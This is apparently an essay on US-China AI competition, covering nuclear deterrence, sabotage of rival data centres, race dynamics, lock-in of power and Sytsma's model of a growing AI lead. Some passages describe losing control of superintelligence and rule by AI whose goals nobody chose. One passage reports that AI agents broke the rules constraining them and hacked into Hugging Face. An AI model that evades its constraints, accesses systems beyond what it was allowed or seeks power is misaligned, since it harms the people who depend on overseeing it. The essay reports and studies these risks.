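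Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think he dismisses the threat too easily. They suggest that humans who wonder whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They add that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They are right that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be real. But this is true of every threat that nobody can describe, so a government can't use it to judge how much to fear this one.

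A more practical disagreement is about time. Fearon's countermeasures work only if the rival carries them out before the attack, and a government that doesn't feel threatened may put off rebuilding its command systems for years. He accepts that delays matter. If one side could find every weakness in its own networks while disabling its rival's networks, its conventional forces might gain a large advantage in the short run. An unexpected six-month lead could be more dangerous than a two-year lead that everyone knew about. Nuclear-armed states could start now on the countermeasures that don't require advanced AI.

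The nuclear objection also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally that does. AI could still help the leading country dominate everybody else, or take territory that a nuclear-armed rival cares about but wouldn't risk its cities for. Fearon mentions that China could use better targeting in an attack on Taiwan. Most countries would consider such an outcome very serious, even though it falls well short of world domination.

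### Whether rivals could stop it

Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack beforehand, even if that expectation was baseless.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this fear could keep the peace. A state that tries to build superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it, and endangers its rivals even if it keeps control, so the rivals have good reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. A state that knows this may not try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

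Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to start quietly. Spies would find out what a rival was building. Bribed or blackmailed insiders could then tamper with the training data, or hackers could degrade the training so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, a state could openly attack the data centres' cooling systems or nearby power plants. Missile strikes would come next, though they think these would probably be unnecessary. Defence would be difficult. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

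If this is right, no country can win by a large, visible effort, because its rivals would stop it in time. But a saboteur has to know when to act. Satellites can easily spot a rival's enormous data centre, but it is much harder to know whether this month's training run is the decisive one or just another model for writing emails and code. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither distinct nor observable. In that case, a state might sabotage an ordinary commercial product, or wait until it was too late to stop its rival.

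Sabotage might also achieve too little. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet delayed the programme but didn't end it. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think that sabotage could plausibly slow AI down but not stop it for good. A delay gives a follower that is six months behind time to catch up, but it helps less if the follower is falling further behind every year.

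The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking the other's data centres over what looks like harmless research, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They are less sure what would happen if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It decided not to, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. This is some evidence that states consider preventive attacks more often than they carry them out.

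To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, and put data centres far from cities. They also want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres. *Against racing to AGI* explains the reason more clearly. If a country protected its AI projects against hackers and spies, its rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be very unstable. Better computer security could therefore make war more likely.

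If the nuclear objection is right and deterrence will survive advanced AI, a follower has much less reason to risk a war by sabotaging its rival's data centres. The follower has a strong reason to attack if deterrence won't survive, but only while its own weapons still work. The most dangerous time would therefore be the months when leaders believed AI was about to make their nuclear deterrent useless, even if it never did.

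A follower could also steal the AI instead of breaking it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this leaves the leader with a dilemma. Poor security lets rivals copy its work and keep up, much as Soviet spies at Los Alamos shortened the American lead, but if security is excellent, rivals who can't keep up may decide to attack. CNAS already recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from getting there. Someone in Beijing has probably thought of doing the same.

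### Whether the winner would control its AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap*, published the following month, criticizes that idea. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. These beliefs lead people to want such a project, but Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds them should be afraid of racing.

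A machine that could overwhelm the armed forces of a superpower would be just as dangerous to the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. The speed needed to gain a decisive lead would also make losing control more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that slow progress would probably not produce such a lead, because rivals would see it coming and interfere, or copy it. The lead would have to come from a very fast jump, perhaps because AI had taken over AI research. But methods for controlling one system may not work on a vastly more capable one, and after a fast jump there would be little time to invent new methods. Competition makes this worse by drawing money and researchers away from work on control.

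The argument is strong but has gaps. A slow lead could become decisive if rivals failed to notice it or couldn't agree to act. AI that did research very quickly might also do research on control very quickly, if people could trust the results. The argument also doesn't count against the position of someone who wants America to stay a little ahead and expects no decisive breakthrough.

Some evidence already suggests that control is difficult. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them, and cite reports on an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People could still contain those agents, and the incident doesn't show how a superintelligence would behave, but developers' trouble with much weaker systems is not encouraging.

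A government might race even if it took all this seriously. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will take the 10 per cent risk.

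The example depends heavily on that comparison. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, there is a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese domination. If it races, it removes the risk of domination but raises the risk of extinction by eight points, to 10 per cent. The United States should therefore hold back if it thinks extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination, and most people, on reflection, probably think so. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton wanted the chance of igniting the atmosphere to be below three in a million before the first atomic test.

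The 20 per cent isn't fixed either, since what China does depends partly on what it expects America to do. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but races if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Under the reading that fits a trust dilemma, their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

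If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so each government would need to be only about 11 per cent sure that the other will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But the result depends on how little a lone winner gains. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure.

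People who want to race generally think that winning would be worth a great deal and that China can't be trusted to hold back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a "healthy lead" would make America safer. In a close race it couldn't pause without risking defeat, but with a lead of, say, a year, it could spend six months making its AI safe and still finish first. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

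Aschenbrenner is right that holding back is the worst choice if China is going to build superintelligence whatever America does, and *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't show otherwise. Katzke and Futerman answer that large data centres are hard to hide, so each side could check on the other. That is true of today's methods, but Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor.

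The healthy lead depends on China putting up with it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways America could avoid a serious risk of war while it built a superintelligence. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. America might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely to work. Or China might still hope to win, but then the race would be close and America would have no spare months for safety. They seem to underrate a fourth possibility, that China would fully understand the stakes and still not dare to attack a nuclear-armed country. America might then keep its lead, but it would be relying entirely on Chinese caution.

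Rendall and colleagues add that a lead makes nobody safer unless the leader chooses to use it for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. It also matters who would control the technology in the winning country. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would give whoever ran it, perhaps one company or a few officials, the same advantage over everybody else at home. That would make a coup much easier, so most Americans could lose power to that small group even if the United States beat China.

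## What it would mean to lock in dominance

A country could gain a decisive strategic advantage and lose it a year later, perhaps because a spy copied its AI. Anyone who fears lasting dominance therefore has to explain what would make the advantage last. The usual answer is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse, but people use the term for at least three things. Market lock-in means that buyers and developers are tied to one country's chips, models and standards. Lead lock-in means that the gap between first and second is hard to close. Political lock-in means that nobody can displace one actor's rule or values.

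None of them automatically brings the others. American companies could sell most of the world's AI even if Chinese models were just as good, and a dictator might make his rule at home permanent with AI that was a few years out of date.

### Customers who can't easily leave

Microsoft Windows is a good test of market lock-in because a court studied it closely and we know what happened next. In April 2000, an American judge found that Windows had over 95 per cent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs (reprinted in Scoop's *Microsoft Court Ruling*). People bought Windows because most programs ran on it, and developers wrote programs for Windows because most people had it. The judge called this the "applications barrier to entry". He also found that rivals would have struggled to attract many customers even if Microsoft had charged far more than a competitive price (U.S.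 Department of Justice, 2006). A newcomer would have needed something like the 70,000 programs that already ran on Windows, though the Cato Institute disputed that argument.

In 2012 Microsoft had more than 80 per cent of the operating system market and Google's Android less than 2.4 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum's *The world’s most popular operating system?* (2017). Five years later Android overtook Windows in internet use, by 37.93 per cent to 37.91 (Fortune, 2017). This happened because people bought phones, which didn't need Windows programs, not because Google persuaded office workers to give up Windows. At the end of 2025 Windows still ran on 71 per cent of desktops and laptops but only 30 per cent of all devices, according to *Usage share of operating systems*. Lock-in can thus last for decades in a market that is becoming less important.

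Microsoft's rivals had also hoped to get around the barrier with Java, a programming language meant to let the same program run on any operating system (FindLaw, *U.S. and Microsoft, A Fight to the Finish?*). Tools that let the same program run on any maker's chips could similarly weaken market lock-in for AI chips. Many developers write software with Nvidia's own tools, so moving to another maker's chips can mean rewriting it. Switching between AI models is usually much easier and sometimes requires changing only a few lines of code. Market lock-in therefore seems more likely for chips and data centres than for models.

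Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, argues in its policy paper *2028* (2026) for "locking in trusted American infrastructure" now because this would deny China the foothold it needs to compete later. China could lock in its own infrastructure with cheap data centres in poorer countries. Either government could then threaten to cut off chips or software updates, but each threat would give buyers a reason to look for another supplier.

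### A lead that rivals can't close

In the same paper, Anthropic also uses the phrase for the lead itself, claiming that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in frontier AI if they act now. It puts the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more, and it expects AI that transforms the economy and the balance of power to arrive by 2028.

Anthropic's reasoning starts with compute. A laboratory with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments, which helps it discover better methods. As models do more of the research, having more chips also lets a laboratory do more research. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If that is right and research depends this heavily on chips, keeping American chips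 out of China would slow Chinese research as well as training.

Anthropic imagines two versions of 2028. In the first, American models are one to two years ahead and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory releases a much better model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, Chinese firms sell to a few autocracies, and Washington uses its strong position to get Beijing to cooperate on safety. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's companies and army adopt AI faster than America's, Chinese hackers get into more foreign networks, and Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer countries because their products are cheap and good enough. The United States still has the best models in this version, so Anthropic clearly doesn't think a small lead is worth much by itself.

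It asks for three policies to bring about the first version:

- stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment
- restrict Chinese access to American models and punish distillation
- promote exports of American AI

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, which would raise costs for its Chinese competitors, protect its models from copying and help it find customers abroad. It also has a non-commercial reason to support them, since companies in a very close race might release models without enough safety testing. Its argument may still be right, but its forecasts need independent support.

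The weakest part of the forecast is its explanation for why Chinese laboratories are so close now. Anthropic calls the existing chip controls "incredibly successful", yet Chinese models have stayed near the frontier, which Anthropic attributes to talent, smuggled or rented chips, and distillation. Closing the loopholes could widen the gap considerably if chips and distillation matter most, but it would achieve much less if Chinese researchers are keeping up mainly because they are very good and ideas spread quickly.

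Even if everything goes as Anthropic hopes, China would get every new capability a year or two after America, so the United States would lock in only a delay. Anthropic itself says that the word "race" can give the "false impression that there is a finish line". A two-year delay could be a nuisance or a military disaster, depending on how fast AI improves. If some useful ability doubled every year, a follower two years behind would have a quarter of the leader's ability, or one sixty-fourth if it doubled every four months.

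The United States would also have to keep renewing this kind of lead. A later president might sell China the chips, an ally might stop enforcing the controls, or a new method might need far less compute. In the letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang describes the hope in Silicon Valley that superintelligence would "lock in the dominance of another American century". He warns that China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more power stations and revives manufacturing.

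The machines that make advanced chips show how long a technological lead can last. The most advanced ones print patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Anthropic argues that without these machines China can't make enough good chips to catch up. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype, although it hadn't yet produced a working chip. ASML's lead is unusually strong, but earlier leaders in chip printing also looked hard to beat. American firms led until Nikon and Canon of Japan overtook them in the 1980s, and ASML passed both in the early 2000s. Those earlier leads lasted about ten or twenty years, which is a long time in business but not permanent.

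### Rule that nobody can displace

Political lock-in could last much longer. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023, first circulated in 2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They don't say how likely this is. They define a feature of the world as locked in once most of the uncertainty about its long-run future has disappeared, so human extinction would also count.

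Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start with why past regimes fell. Foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology changed what people believed, or soldiers joined a rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. They think AGI could remove each of these causes, in three steps.

The first step is to store the regime's goals without loss, which seems feasible. Written laws preserve words, but once their authors are dead, nobody can ask them how to apply the laws to something new. A regime could instead store an AI that had learned its founders' views in detail, and consult it on hard cases. Copying errors wouldn't be much of a problem. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies on different continents would prevent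 a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

But copying a goal perfectly doesn't help if the goal was badly specified. Suppose the founders tell the AI to make sure that all decisions are democratic, and a rich man then makes a million digital copies of himself. The AI has to decide whether the copies can vote, and the founders may never have thought about it. Their stored minds could give an answer, but it might depend on who explained the problem and in what order. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest asking many fresh copies of these minds, briefing each one differently, and letting them argue. That would help, though it wouldn't create an opinion that the founders never had. Even if the founders fail to specify their goals, the regime could still lock in something nobody wanted.

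The second step is to build AI that carries out the goals faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for very capable systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a dominant regime would face an easier problem than today's companies. It would need AI only about as capable as humans, and it could accept slow and expensive methods because it could ban competing systems. To stop the AI's goals from drifting as it learned, the regime could reset it often, have fresh copies check the experienced ones, and test them all in simulated crises. They still consider this the least certain part of their argument, since they can't rule out every source of drift.

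Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that a long life brings stable values. Cities, companies and nations can survive for centuries, but their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but in practice it "consistently rots", partly because everything around it changes. A regime that was very afraid of value drift could stop such changes by halting philosophy and even technological progress. It could do so safely only if it had no rivals, because a country that stopped inventing things would eventually lose to one that didn't. So the second step may depend on the third.

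The third step is to remove the rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a regime that already has unchallenged economic and military power, and ask whether anyone could overthrow it. Its soldiers, police and engineers would be loyal AI systems, so strikes and mutinies wouldn't work. If necessary, it could assign an AI to watch each person all the time. They estimate that renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world economy. But they note that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a 300-fold fall, the surveillance would cost about $2.3 trillion a year, less than the world now spends on its armed forces. They also think a regime could manage with much less surveillance, as long as it stopped people from building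 weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

The harder question is how anyone would get that much power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that the institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's major powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) objects that this assumes something close to world peace. Such an agreement does look far off, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's claim was about feasibility. The other route is for one country to defeat or disarm the rest, and nuclear weapons are an obstacle to that.

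Outside shocks are less of a problem than they may seem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation in any century. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. AI systems would be hardier, since they don't eat or catch diseases, and could run on nuclear power if volcanic dust blocked the sun. Alien civilisations could interfere, but probably not for a billion years or more. A more immediate danger is a computer attack that hits every copy of an AI system at once, though Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are unsure about this. If a regime ran everything on similar software, such an attack could bring it down suddenly, even after centuries of stability.

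### What long-lived regimes show

North Korea is probably the closest thing today to a locked-in dictatorship. One family has ruled it since 1948, through a famine and two successions. The regime still depends on human guards and officials, and on China's tolerance. AI could make it less dependent on the guards.

Ideas can outlast regimes. Chinese emperors made Confucianism the official doctrine about two thousand years ago, and it survived the fall of one dynasty after another. It lost its official position in the early twentieth century, after foreign industrial powers had repeatedly defeated China. This fits the argument that lasting political lock-in requires removing rivals.

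Aging may limit dictators' rule less than people assume. An unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, apparently because most lose power in other ways first. A ruler who didn't age would still need to prevent coups and invasions.

The philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* made the idea of value lock-in much better known. He compares history to molten glass that can still take many shapes but may soon set. He draws on the history of China, where many philosophies competed during the ancient period called the Hundred Schools of Thought. By the Song dynasty, the culture had become much more rigid. MacAskill thinks the world is now in a similar period of competition, and that AI could end it. He thinks conquest is perhaps the most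 likely way for one set of values to take over.

Schliesser replies that the Hundred Schools coincided with the Warring States period, when no single empire ruled China. He thinks the lack of an empire partly explains why so many philosophies could compete, and that MacAskill pays too little attention to institutions that keep power divided. He also points out that writing, which let ideas last for thousands of years, greatly increased their variety. AI might do the same, unless somebody controls it well enough to prevent that.

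MacAskill also wanted to lock in some institutions to prevent worse forms of lock-in. Hanson thinks this is dangerous, because any central power strong enough to limit competition between values could also stop those values from changing. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to anyone who would lock in an American lead to keep the world open.

### Lock-in without a breakthrough

MacAskill has since revised his account. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, the research group where he now works, he calls "lock-in" an awkward term. It suggests that nobody could change things, when the more likely danger is a ruler who could change them but never wants to. He prefers "path-dependence", meaning that early events have partly predictable effects that last a very long time. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about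 how good the long-term future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

He has also become more worried about timing. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he used to doubt whether we live at an especially important moment in history, but now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He added that expert forecasters mostly don't share his views. Others who take political lock-in seriously have acknowledged how little work supports it. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) he called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

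The most useful addition in MacAskill's later essay is the idea of "lock-in escape velocity". A government might at first secure its power for only ten years. If it uses those years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty, and so on, it never needs a single decisive moment. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period. If every period lasts ten years, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or a century. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, it has the same chance of surviving ten periods, which now add up to more than 10,000 years. To last forever, the government would also have to keep reducing its chance of failure from one period to the next.

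Political lock-in might not need a single dominant power. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them indefinitely, if each could check that the other's systems would uphold it. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that every country kept what it had. In both cases the initial balance of power would matter a great deal, even if no country had won the race.

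A breakthrough doesn't guarantee lock-in. The winner might leak the technology, as the United States did with the bomb, or choose not to use it. An elected government might use it and then lose the next election. Even a dictator with superintelligence could change his mind or give up power, though MacAskill doubts that the sort of person who becomes a world dictator would. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it possible that almost nobody would want an institution they couldn't later change.

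### Who might end up in charge

Most people who talk about dominance have a country in mind, but a company could become dominant first. Hanson quotes MacAskill's comparison with the East India Company, which ruled large parts of India. The British government took over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion, and the company could do little to stop it. An AI company is in a similar position as long as its government can send police to its offices. It could have market lock-in and a large lead and still lose everything to a new law. To achieve political lock-in, it would have to capture its government or become stronger than it.

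A faction seizing power in its own country would have an easier task than a country trying to dominate the world, because it wouldn't need to defeat a foreign army. Dictators have always needed people to spy, make arrests and shoot, and those people sometimes refuse. Anthropic argues that AI could extend the Chinese Communist Party's power by replacing human enforcers, but the argument applies to a group of officials or generals in any country, including the United States. If such a group took over a nuclear-armed state and gave its police work to loyal AI, foreign governments could do very little about it, because the nuclear weapons that make world domination so difficult would also protect the dictatorship.

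The winner could also be AI itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people keep building more capable systems without learning to control them, the likely result is rule by AI whose goals nobody chose. Such a ruler wouldn't age, could copy itself, and wouldn't depend on human soldiers. But like a human dictator, it would have to make sure its successor shared its goals whenever it built a more capable system to replace itself.

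## How a small lead could grow

A small lead can become permanent if it keeps growing. Being ahead can help the leader pull further ahead, for example if its better AI also does better research. But the follower can copy what already works, which usually takes fewer resources than discovering it. The lead grows if being ahead speeds up the leader more than copying speeds up the follower, and shrinks if copying has the larger effect.

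A toy example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether a lead shrinks or grows. Suppose one country's AI is 20 per cent more productive than its rival's, a ratio of 1.2. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 0.18. Logarithms treat equal proportional gains equally, so going from one to two counts the same as going from two to four. If the logarithm shrinks by 15 per cent a year, the lead is only about 4 per cent after ten years. If the logarithm grows by 15 per cent a year, the leader is about 2.1 times as productive as the follower after ten years and about 20 times as productive after twenty.

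A growing lead can look harmless for a long time. The leader gains less than 3 per cent on the follower in the first year, but over 50 per cent in the twenty-first. The size of the initial lead matters much less than the balance between feedback and catch-up. A lead that started at 5 per cent and grew in the same way would reach the same twentyfold ratio about nine years later. If feedback adds 25 per cent a year to the logarithm of the lead and copying removes 10 per cent, the logarithm grows by 15 per cent a year. Swapping the two rates makes it shrink by 15 per cent a year.

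### Three ways to pull ahead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report from February, models when a lead in AGI would grow. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which feedback keeps widening the leader's economic lead until the follower can no longer contest it. This is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, and Sytsma says it doesn't imply that the leader could coerce anyone.

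The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- technology, or how good each side's AI is
- deployment, or how widely its economy uses that AI
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy that run it
- capital, meaning other productive assets such as machines and buildings

Each gap is a logarithm, as in the toy example. Together, the technology, deployment and capital gaps determine how much richer the leader is. Hardware matters because it limits deployment.

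If both sides have plenty of hardware, two equations drive the model once the leader's initial head start has faded:

yearly change in technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *b* × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = *c* × technology gap + *d* × deployment gap

The number *a* is positive if better AI speeds up AI research more than copying helps rivals catch up, and negative if copying has the larger effect. *b* measures how much a country learns about improving AI by using it widely, and *c* measures how strongly better AI encourages people to use it. Sytsma assumes that *d* is always negative, because slow adopters tend to catch up.

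The gaps shrink if *a* + *d* is negative and *ad* is greater than *bc*. Suppose each gap would shrink by 20 per cent a year on its own, so *a* and *d* are both −0.2 and *ad* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *bc* is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, *bc* is 0.09, and the lead eventually grows by about 10 per cent a year because each gap adds to the other faster than it would shrink by itself.

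This gives two of Sytsma's three routes to a decisive economic advantage. The best-known is recursive self-improvement, where *a* is positive because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, though other writers reserve that term for something more extreme. The second is learning from deployment, where *a* is negative but *bc* is large enough to offset it.

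The remaining route is reinvested profits, which matter when hardware is scarce. The leader can't use more AI than its data centres can run. This limit helps the follower at first, but the leader is also richer, so it can build more data centres, use more AI, learn from it and become richer still. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink by 20 per cent a year on their own. If the richer country's extra income has a fairly weak effect on its hardware (0.05 in the model), *b* must be above 0.6 for the lead to grow. If the effect is twice as strong, *b* only has to be above 0.2. In Sytsma's calibration, the stronger effect corresponds to spending about 10 per cent of GDP on AI infrastructure, which he compares to wartime mobilisation.

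Investment can also respond quickly or slowly to success, so the model has four cases: plentiful or scarce hardware, each with fast or slow investment. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment only delays the income gap, because the technology gap keeps growing. When hardware is scarce, investment and hardware affect each other, and a growing lead depends on a more complicated condition but is still possible.

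Sytsma's main finding is that an intelligence explosion would be enough to produce a decisive economic advantage but isn't required for one. A follower could copy every new model within months and still fall behind because it couldn't afford to run enough of them. The advantage might not even go to the country with the best models. In a shorter, online version of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that China is good at deploying technology and building infrastructure on a large scale, which could put it ahead.

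### What 4,000 simulations can tell us

Nobody knows the real values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values picked at random from wide ranges. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and investment was either fast or slow, which gave eight combinations with 500 runs each. Each run covered twenty years.

He labels a run "DEA-100" if the lead keeps growing and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within the twenty years. If their incomes started equal, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

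| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but stays below DEA-100 | DEA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
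| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but hardly changes how often the lead fades. This fits the toy example, where the initial lead affects how soon the gap becomes huge but not whether it grows. In the middle group of runs, the leader is on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after twenty years, which few people would call dominance.

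Of the 2,024 runs that reached DEA-100, 1,942 involved self-improving AI. Another 80 reached it through reinvested profits, and only two through learning from deployment alone. Deployment often starts the process, but the leader then runs short of hardware and has to rely on reinvested profits. With self-improving AI, the median time to DEA-100 is about 10 years, although some runs take only three. Without it, the median is about 14.5 years.

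These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so it would be a mistake to read them as probabilities. He drew *a* from between −0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely, and any positive value makes the lead grow. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had a growing lead built in. Of the other 1,500 or so, more than half ended with the lead fading, and only 82, or about 5 per cent, reached DEA-100. In the model, then, self-improvement isn't necessary for extreme dominance, but extreme dominance is rare without it.

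The upper limit of 0.5 is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling the available compute every six months. He assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed would remain after rivals copied the advances. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and only two fifths of the range would be positive. The disagreement is about how quickly followers copy, which the model takes as given.

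In the runs that reached DEA-100, Sytsma also lets the follower respond once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its infrastructure building, while "ecosystem containment" discourages other countries from using the leader's AI. The table shows the percentage of DEA-100 outcomes that each response prevented.

| Response | With self-improving AI | Without it |
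|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Medium denial | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Strong denial | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Strong containment | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Denial works well against reinvested profits because it weakens several steps in the process at once. It does little against self-improving AI, where even strong denial delays the hundredfold gap by only about 1.3 years on average. Strong denial is more effective if the follower acts while the gap is still small, when it prevents about a quarter of the outcomes that involve self-improving AI. Sytsma concludes that weak early action is more effective than strong late action. This is less clear in the runs without self-improving AI, where strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

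The follower would find it hard in practice to impose these policies on a leader five times as rich. They resemble American controls on chip exports to China, except that the United States is the leader. A poor follower could restrict the leader in this way only if it controlled something the leader needed and couldn't easily replace.

### The assumptions behind the model

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly. He relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible. But his alternative formula covers only cases where AI and people can still replace each other fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above one), so an economy with enough AI no longer depends on human work. If some human work remained essential, adding more AI would eventually achieve almost nothing. For example, a hospital whose AI diagnosed every patient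 instantly could still treat only as many patients as its nurses could handle.

He also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under its owners' control. This assumption favours the leader, which uses AI more widely and would suffer more if it failed. If the leader had handed control of its power grid and banks to an AI and then had to switch it off, it could lose its lead in a week, while a follower that used less AI might be barely affected.

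The numbers in the model also stay fixed for twenty years, but copying probably becomes more rewarding as the gap grows, because there is more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up sped up, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might be very large by then. He also leaves out allies and most trade. A follower that could buy the leader's AI would share some of the benefits, at least until the leader stopped selling.

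Even a hundredfold lead in income wouldn't by itself let a country overcome a rival's nuclear weapons, and Sytsma leaves open whether such wealth would lead to military dominance.

### When self-improvement feeds itself

Since self-improvement accounts for 96 per cent of the DEA-100 outcomes, it matters a lot whether it is realistic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

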